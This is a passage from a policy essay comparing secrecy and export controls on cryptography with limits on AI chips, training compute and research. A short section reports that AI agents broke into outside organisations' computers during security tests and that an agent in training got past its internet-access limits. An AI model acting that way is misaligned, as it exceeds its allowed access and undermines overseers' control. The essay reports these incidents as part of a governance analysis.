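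Posing the problem seems to have been harder than solving it. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's idea to a method like RSA, while the MIT group took about five months after Diffie and Hellman published the problem. A government that keeps a method secret but reveals that it exists may therefore be giving away much of what it wants to protect.

It's hard to see what Britain gained. GCHQ and its American partner, the National Security Agency (NSA), may have read foreign messages for a little longer, but nobody outside the agencies has the records to judge. The delay also postponed a technology that mainly protects people, although few people had a computer to use it on in 1973.

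### Pressure on academics, 1977 to 1981

The NSA makes codes for the American government and breaks other people's. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might violate arms export law by presenting cryptography papers at international meetings. He wrote as a private citizen, and the NSA denied that it had prompted him.

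Hellman and two of his students were due to speak at a conference at Cornell that October. Stanford's lawyers were willing to defend Hellman but thought the students would be at greater legal risk, so he gave their talks while they stood beside him. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for some months, although thousands of people had requested it after a column in *Scientific American*. The government prosecuted nobody, and MIT later sent the copies.

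In April 1978 the Patent Office, acting on the NSA's advice, issued secrecy orders on two inventions. One was an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was a voice scrambler for radios, from a group of inventors in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai. The orders forbade the inventors to discuss their inventions, on pain of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted his order in June. It lifted Nicolai's in October.

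Secrecy orders depend on inventors bringing their inventions to officials. That works reasonably well for a device whose maker wants a patent, but a mathematician who wants credit has no reason to apply for one before publishing. The two orders delayed two products by a few months and made academics and journalists much more suspicious of the NSA.

The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then tried to negotiate. In February 1981 a study group that the American Council on Education had set up at the NSA's request recommended voluntary review. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could suggest changes, which the authors could refuse. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. The plan resembled Gregory Breit's censorship of fission papers in 1940, but researchers no longer had a war as a reason to comply, and most cryptographers thought their work would make the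 public safer.

Review let the NSA see some research early and put little burden on academics. It didn't slow the field, which held its first annual conference in Santa Barbara that August. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its employee Merkle, and Xerox agreed. Someone gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

### Export limits and the Bernstein case

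The export rules affected products far more than the voluntary review affected papers. American law classed encryption software as a munition, so a firm needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, though Americans could use whatever encryption they liked at home. From 1992 the department readily approved mass-market programs if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. A 128-bit key, which American customers could have, has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 a researcher in France took eight days to recover a message protected by a 40-bit key.

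The rules did delay strong encryption in ordinary products for most of the decade. Large software firms sold openly and obeyed the law, like the banks that stopped processing payments to gambling sites. Some software firms sold everyone the weak version to avoid maintaining two.

The people officials most wanted to stop could easily get around the export rules. PGP reached foreign computers soon after Zimmermann released it in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996. The rules also exempted printed books. In 1994, the State Department let a cryptography textbook leave the country but not a disk containing code from its pages. In 1997, PGP's supporters used the exemption to take more than 6,000 printed pages of its source code abroad and scanned them in Norway.

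Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged that line in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the source code and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed an export licence, and in 1995 he sued. In April 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

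The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the panel could do so. The case ended in 2003 without a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code, but it left the government some room to regulate what code does.

Under the rules of January 2000, firms could export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single government review, and people who published source code mainly had to notify officials. The lawsuits and lost sales had both contributed to the change. A 1999 George Washington University survey had found 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, so foreign buyers no longer needed American ones.

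The controls probably helped the NSA for several years, though the evidence is secret. But in 2015, fifteen years after the rules had changed, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade encryption, which put their visitors at risk. Vermeer compares four technologies with AI, and encryption is the only one whose governance he tells policymakers to be cautious about copying.

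### What the AI companies found in 2026

A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of particles. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large enough one could break RSA and the elliptic-curve methods that have partly replaced it. Nobody is publicly known to have built one that large. In 2024 the American standards institute, NIST, issued its first post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Governments expected to spend years moving to them.

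AI made the move more urgent. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, and that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards or immediately threaten the public. They had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

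The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has called the discovery "new" and "valid", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of German and British press reports.

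Neither the agencies nor the two companies have said which methods are affected. The Straits Times' *Do not ignore this* reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet firm Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told a questioner to assume "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". He may have been giving cautious advice rather than describing the finding.

Some early accounts confused this result with a theoretical attack that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That attack would run on quantum computers and targets the kind of mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an American official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. The two companies also call the findings unrelated.

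### The reported request to pause

The evidence for a pause is weaker. The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

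VandeHei (2026), in the Axios column *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the administration asked AI companies to pause, but says it's unclear whether all of them did. He includes Google, to a lesser extent, among the companies that had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. He writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. No agency or company has confirmed that. The White House had already asked OpenAI to limit the release of one model, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*, so the request to pause would fit a wider pattern.

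OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention a request in their joint statement. They defend the testing and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The news agency AFP inferred from this that the tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). That is a reasonable inference, but continued testing wouldn't show that the companies refused a request, because a small team could go on testing under the arrangement the New York Times described.

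According to VandeHei, intelligence officials wanted less of this work partly because they feared China could steal it. The Soviet Union still had years of work to do after its spies obtained the design of the atomic bomb, but someone who stole a code-breaking method might need only a computer, or a great many if VandeHei's account is right. Pausing can't remove what the companies have already found, but it limits how much more there is to steal.

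The argument against a pause is that others may soon make the same discoveries. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately, apparently within months of each other. If they found the same ones, any laboratory with a similar model might soon find them too. If they found different ones, there may be several more to find. Either way, new discoveries will probably stay secret for less time than the three to seven years that GCHQ's stayed out of public view.

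### How urgent was it?

Official accounts of the urgency differed on 2 December. The NSA announced that the AI findings, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems". The NSA, the White House's cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Hindustan Times reported. That evening eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to move to the new standards as soon as possible. Reuters could not reconcile the two official statements with each other or with the companies' warning, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears*.

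The official statements may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. The NSA was mainly addressing the operators of military and intelligence systems, whose equipment stays in use for years and whose secrets matter for decades. But Prince wrote "Do not underestimate it", while Britain's cyber agency repeated its existing advice to complete early migration by January 2031. An ordinary company could not have told from these statements whether it had months or years to prepare.

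Bitcoin fell to a two-year low. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that by 5 December an American official was assuring the public that "the world is not ending". Saying precisely what was at risk would have reduced the confusion but also told attackers where to look.

The companies' plans for their own systems may be the most informative evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved their migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish sooner. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

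### What withholding the details can buy

Withholding the details delays the day when somebody hostile has the method. Unless organisations replace the vulnerable encryption before that day, they are no safer when it comes. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for the danger from quantum computers, and it works for this one too. Let r be the number of years until an adversary has the method, m the years until an organisation has replaced its encryption, and s the years for which its data must stay secret. The data are safe only if

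m + s < r

Secrecy increases r and faster migration reduces m. The two longer delays at GCHQ, about 3.4 and 6.8 years, give illustrative values for r. OpenAI and Anthropic aim to finish migrating in about half a year, and the federal deadline is about four years away. The table shows how long the last message sent under the old encryption would stay secret.

| Years until an adversary has the method | Replacement takes half a year | Replacement takes four years |
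|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 2.9 years | None: the adversary can read new messages for about 7 months |
| 6.8 | 6.3 years | 2.8 years |

A card payment only needs to stay private briefly, so either of the faster migrations would protect it. A medical record that must stay private for thirty years isn't safe in any of these cases. An organisation that never migrates gets no lasting protection from secrecy, however long r is.

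Encrypted messages that adversaries have already copied are an exception. According to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, the NSA warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" so that they can decrypt it later. New encryption cannot protect those copies. Delaying decryption is the only protection left, and it helps because many secrets lose their value with age.

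Researchers who find software flaws have long used delayed disclosure in this way. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses. He told the main software makers privately, and they released fixes together on 8 July. He planned to withhold the details for another month, but other specialists worked out the flaw from what he had said, and the details were public within two weeks. The delay was still useful because the fixes were available before the details became public.

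A mathematical weakness takes much longer to fix. If RSA's mathematics is unsound, companies can't repair it with a small update, so every organisation has to find and replace its uses of the old methods. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA warned that some security functions built into hardware may be impossible to update after purchase. The agency recommends isolating and monitoring systems that their owners can't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Long and expensive development usually slows down whoever wants to misuse a discovery, but here the defenders have to do that work.

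Those defenders had something to migrate to only because research into attacks had been open. According to a White House memo to federal agencies, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), NIST's standards came out of a ten-year process in which many of the world's leading cryptographers tried to break the candidates. In 2022 academics broke two of them, Rainbow and SIKE, on ordinary computers, after each had survived several years of study. If governments had discouraged such work, organisations might now be installing Rainbow or SIKE.

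Anthropic's paper of 30 November is another example of this kind of testing. The company says it is now somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the mathematics behind the two standards. The Free Press Journal reports that outside experts told Fortune the attack is far from practical and organisations should keep migrating. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended combining several methods, so that data stay protected if one fails. A pause only on work on RSA and elliptic curves would allow this testing to continue, but a pause on all AI research into cryptography would also stop the search for flaws in the replacements while organisations are hurrying to install them.

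## Artificial intelligence: limits on chips, training and finished models

A programmer may be able to use a new code-breaking method within days, but a company building one of the most capable AI models needs tens of thousands of specialised chips. The company trains the model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can then run the model without repeating the training. People who want to restrict AI development therefore focus on compute, the computing power used in training, which they measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

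Governments have restricted the sale of chips and, for a few weeks in 2026, the use of two finished models. No government is known to have capped the size of training runs. Such a cap could work for a few years, but research keeps reducing the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed cap would weaken every year.

### Why compute is the proposed chokepoint

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. A rough calculation gives a similar number. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40% of its rated speed. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 145,000 of these chips for 100 days. At 700 watts each, they would draw roughly 100 megawatts before cooling, so the site would be hard to hide from anyone with satellite images or access to electricity records.

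Chips are also easy to count where they are made. A few factories make virtually all advanced chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. In these respects, training resembles producing fissile material.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, give another reason to regulate compute. Tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, while a regulator can measure compute before the model exists. They admit that compute is only an indirect measure of risk. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

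### How governments would enforce a cap on training

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also favours a halt. He describes a system adapted from a draft international agreement that would also restrict some research. Governments would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP and move every large group of chips into registered data centres. They would track new chips from the factory to ensure they went only to those data centres, and other countries could check compliance. Companies could keep running existing models.

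Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to the tax system. An employer withholds tax before paying wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. Similarly, sellers would check their customers and record each chip transfer, and inspectors would later compare the records with what they found in data centres. Manufacturers might also build limits into the chips, for example so that they stop working unless a licence is regularly renewed. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly changes to hardware, aren't ready to use.

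Regulators could limit the speed of a data centre as well as the total computation in a training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals for closer scrutiny of data centres that exceed 10²⁰ operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, a data centre would take 58 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but less than three hours to reach 10²⁴. Almost any large data centre could exceed a low cap on training in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing to enforce one.

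Checking how a data centre uses its chips is harder than finding the building. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use without seeing a company's secrets, and their equipment would have to withstand tampering by a government. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, two rival countries that didn't trust the equipment could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the economic benefit of running existing models. Governments might also refuse to open military data centres to inspectors, though the United States and the Soviet Union did accept intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties.

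An agreement also has to leave each country enough time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals that keep acquiring chips. In its example, total compute doubles every six months, so the longer the pause has lasted, the sooner a country that secretly resumes development catches up. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but 5.7 months after two years. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The inputs are assumptions, so the exact dates mean little, but the model gives a good reason to limit chip production as well as chip use.

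### What chip export controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which also placed the weights of some models under export control for the first time. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the rule covered unpublished weights from training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

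Smuggling is one of two ways people have got around the chip controls. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that it happens because the controls govern sales without checking where a chip ends up. In October 2026 federal officers arrested the owner of a California server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Nvidia chips worth a reported $1 billion reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. In the known cases, investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

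Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips also got around the limits by renting time on them in foreign data centres, which was apparently legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as a result.

American policy also changed direction in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is less advanced than its best chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and the chips had to pass independent tests. But the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, then restricted imports. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*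 (James, 2026), the first deliveries reached the mainland in August, and each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. That is about four times the number of chips in the training run above, and the H200 computes about as fast as the H100. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related products there in the previous quarter.

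The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), acted to limit renting in the same week, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

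At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s could do just under 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, about one-fiftieth of a 5 × 10²⁶-FLOP run. The rule could therefore seriously obstruct a Chinese company that wanted to train a leading model on rented chips, though a company might still rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centres.

The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that its regulations didn't cover the sale of computing time, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate those sales.

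It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that access to foreign data centres mattered. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting that they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. If the study is right, the controls failed badly to keep Chinese developers from using the banned chips, but the developers also wanted them enough to go to some trouble for them. In the long run, the controls may strengthen the Chinese chip industry by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

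### The gap between open and closed models

Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download (open models), while others keep the weights private and sell access (closed models). In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Several of the strongest open models come from China, so the small gap looks like evidence that the chip controls have failed.

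The four-month gap is weak evidence for that. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, and the Chinese developers may have used American chips anyway. They can also learn from methods that other companies publish and from the answers that closed models give, so they need less compute than the leader did. Companies sometimes delay or restrict their strongest models, so a comparison of released models may understate the lead. Four months can also represent a large difference in capability when AI is improving quickly.

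The estimate does show that a government may have little time to respond if a closed model turns out to be dangerous. An open model with similar capabilities could follow within months, and nobody could recall it.

### The directive of June 2026 and the review system

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding exploitable flaws in software, and gave access only to a few dozen trusted organisations. In June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public. Within days the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, citing reports that users could bypass the safeguards.

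The order came on 12 June and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026). Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June the government let some vetted users back onto Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with tighter safeguards.

This was a restriction on deployment. It worked within hours because customers reached the models through Anthropic's own computers, but it would not have stopped people from using weights they had already downloaded. It also cut off ordinary customers all over the world, and a legal technology company with staff in Canada sued the government over the loss.

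Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement. But on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until officials approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can hardly regard the review as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The center is a critic of the administration, but FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June.

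The administration finished the detailed rules in early August and kept them secret. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), they were still unpublished in mid-October. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that the review exempts open models. If so, the government reviews only models that it could later order a company to withdraw, since nobody can withdraw an open model.

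### The companies' own pauses

AI companies also paused some of their own training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

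A second pause at OpenAI went further. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

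These pauses show that a company can stop training quickly when its managers want to. But they followed embarrassing failures, and the companies chose what to stop and when to restart. Outsiders could not check independently. Anthropic had also dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

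A short pause may set a leading developer back less than it fears. In Gan's example, a rival that is six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops completely, because 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already done. A pause of a few weeks would shorten that lead only slightly. The example describes countries, though, and a company whose competitors are only weeks behind has less room to pause.

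### How long a cap on training would last

The main objection to a training cap is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Suppose a dangerous capability needs F FLOP today, the cap is C, and progress divides the requirement by g each year. The number of years until someone could reach the capability without exceeding the cap is

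t = ln(F/C) ÷ ln(g)

If F is 5 × 10²⁶, five times the threshold in the withdrawn American rule on weights, and C is 10²⁴, the requirement has to fall 500-fold. The table shows the result for several values of g.

| Yearly reduction in the compute required (g) | Where the value comes from | Years the cap lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Illustration of strict limits on research | 15.3 |
| 3-fold | Low end of Barnett's range | 5.7 |
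| 6-fold | Intermediate value | 3.5 |
| 16-fold | Intermediate value | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | High end of Barnett's range | 1.5 |

The published estimates measure different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, found that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halves roughly every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a figure of 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7.

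How well a model predicts text is only a rough guide to what it can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests of ability on a single scale, and uses it to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given score falls. It found faster progress than earlier work did, but the results are broadly consistent. Barnett reports a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The high figures may partly reflect small models that learn from the output of large ones. That kind of progress would slow if nobody could train the large ones.

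Tadepalli finds that estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, more than estimates of any other quantity in the calculation. Without restrictions on research, the cap could therefore last from a year and a half to almost six years, and nobody can say with much confidence which is more likely.

Governments could start with a lower cap. Cutting C to a tenth adds 2.1 years if g is 3, but only about seven months if g is 60. They could also lower the cap every year to keep pace with research, but that would soon become impractical. With g at 3 and a cap kept at 1/500 of the requirement, the cap after five years would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. One H100 could do that much computation in four months, so inspectors would have to search for individual chips instead of data centres.

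Limits on research can gain more time than a development control, as in the model of falling cost. In the table, lowering g from 3 to 1.5 adds almost ten years, and Barnett accordingly thinks that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. But this gain depends on the limits working, and enforcing them may be much harder than counting chips.

### Whether algorithmic progress itself needs compute

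Supporters of a cap can reply that it would slow research too. Researchers have to test their ideas, and some ideas can be shown to work only in large models. If nobody could train a large model, g might fall without any ban on research.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supplies the best evidence for this. Ho estimated in 2024 that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. *On the Origin* accounts for a gain of about 3,360-fold, and finds that most of it came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the decade might have been just 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year, which is slower than the improvement in computer hardware.

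So someone who could train only tiny models would have benefited much less from the past decade of research. But a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred million times larger than the small runs in that comparison, and it would allow training runs about three times the size of the one for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers would also keep the improvements they have already found at large scale. And because the cap doesn't limit the number of runs, a data centre that could do one run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could instead do 500 experiments at the cap. The reply is stronger for a system that also limits the total compute for experiments.

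Progress could also speed up under a cap if AI systems do more of the research. The cap would allow this because running an existing model isn't training. Tadepalli models whether such systems could keep accelerating AI progress while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed, and finds that they do in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli's model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which supporters of the reply rely on, so it doesn't refute them, but it shows why assuming a constant g may be optimistic. If g were 3 for two years and then rose to 16, the cap would last about three and a half years instead of 5.7.

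### Copied weights

A second weakness of a cap on training is that people can copy a finished model without training one. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and so fit on an ordinary portable drive. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. People can also modify a published model, for example to remove its safeguards, with a small fraction of the compute used to train it.

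Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch small groups of chips as well as large data centres. Deleting the model might not reassure rivals, because developers routinely store many copies during training and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Governments can keep track of uranium by weighing it and sealing the container, but they have no similar method for files.

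This makes the timing of a cap important. If governments impose it before anyone has trained a dangerous model, they only have to prevent large training runs. Once such a model exists, they have to find every copy, and the value of the cap depends on how well companies have guarded the weights.

### When it might become too late

Barnett's paper lists 15 events that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to, and sorts them by how easily governments could reverse them. Four look reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and governments' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and the growth of distributed training, in which developers split one large training run across many small sites.

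He considers five of the events almost impossible to reverse. Three are developing a dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing one that can copy itself and operate without people. The other two are algorithmic progress and the arrival of new methods that need far less compute. All five involve information that people can copy. The events involving hardware are easier to reverse, because a government can still find a chip years after it was sold.

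Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor them, and talking to China. These measures are fairly cheap and would be useful even if a government never imposed a cap. The argument for urgency is less certain, because Barnett doesn't estimate how likely any of the events is or when it might happen, and a warning about unknown thresholds could justify early action against almost any technology.

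### Chips and uranium

Critics doubt that the nuclear model suits AI. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a compute threshold is likely to miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose trying to keep AI in few hands. They think such a policy would be very hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies, and that preparing for misuse would be safer.

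The history of nuclear weapons supports some of these doubts. Most governments never wanted a bomb, whereas almost every government and large company wants more AI, so controls on chips face much stronger demand. Chips also have far more uses than highly enriched uranium. A strict limit on them would affect scientists, hospitals and film studios, but registering large data centres and letting them operate normally would affect those users little.

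The two technologies are more alike in production. Making advanced chips is at least as difficult as enriching uranium, and even fewer organisations can do it. The technologies differ after production. A bomb still needs several kilograms of fissile material, as it did in 1945, and publishing more physics will not reduce that to a gram. But if the compute needed to train a dangerous AI model falls threefold a year, a stock of chips too small to train one today could be enough in 2032.

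## Artificial intelligence: withholding or banning research

A cap on training weakens every year unless research slows or its results are kept from spreading. AI companies can withhold what they discover, companies and governments can guard unpublished methods against theft, and governments can forbid some research. Companies already withhold discoveries routinely. Governments have begun to write rules on guarding methods, but a ban exists only as a draft that no government has adopted. Withholding and guarding slow everyone except the company that made the discovery, while a ban would slow that company too.

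### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full version of 1.5 billion weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. In May it said it would release larger versions in stages and watch how people used each one.

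Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* reconstructs what happened next, drawing on 42 interviews with people in AI research between 2019 and 2021. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full model and planned to release it. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used computing time worth roughly $43,000. OpenAI's policy staff called him and described possible misuses in more detail, but he still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then told him that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless, but that the habit of letting a laboratory take its time when it was unsure about a model's safety mattered because later models would be more dangerous. Leahy agreed and did not release his model, which turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's.

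In August, six months after OpenAI began withholding the full GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a model of the same size online. It generally scored slightly worse on tests than the full GPT-2 but better than OpenAI's second-largest version. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, after nearly nine months, partly because similar models were already available.

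Copying GPT-2 took little expertise. Leahy thought the code OpenAI released was about 80% of what he needed. The main obstacle was computing power, and Google removed it by giving him and the Brown students free time on its chips. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted researchers to publish work done on its hardware because that would attract customers. The Brown project used about $500,000 worth of computing, but Gokaslan said most of it was wasted and a patient person could have trained the model for under $10,000. Google's staff asked the students to release it quietly. Nvidia, a rival chip maker, withheld the weights of its own large language model but published the code for training one. Both companies had a commercial reason to help others copy what OpenAI was trying to restrict.

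Large companies mostly cooperated. Google, Microsoft and Facebook each held back at least one model because of possible risks, and the start-up Hugging Face waited for OpenAI to release its largest version first. Shevlane argues that companies find withholding research easier than universities because they review papers before publication and can give orders to their staff. In 1940 Gregory Breit could censor fission research with the help of a few journal editors, but AI researchers can post papers and code themselves. Secrecy also attracted some of them, and Leahy said that making something off-limits made it more enticing.

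It is hard to say what the delay achieved. OpenAI later reported that it hadn't seen the disinformation it had feared on public platforms, so there may have been little harm to prevent. During the delay, most outside researchers couldn't study the full model, and OpenAI named only four groups with special access. GPT-2 was also unusually easy to copy. Its successor, GPT-3, took far more computing to train, and OpenAI let people use it only through the company's own computers. Withholding therefore lasts longer when a discovery is expensive to use, so it partly relies on the same chokepoint as a cap on training.

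### What laboratories publish now

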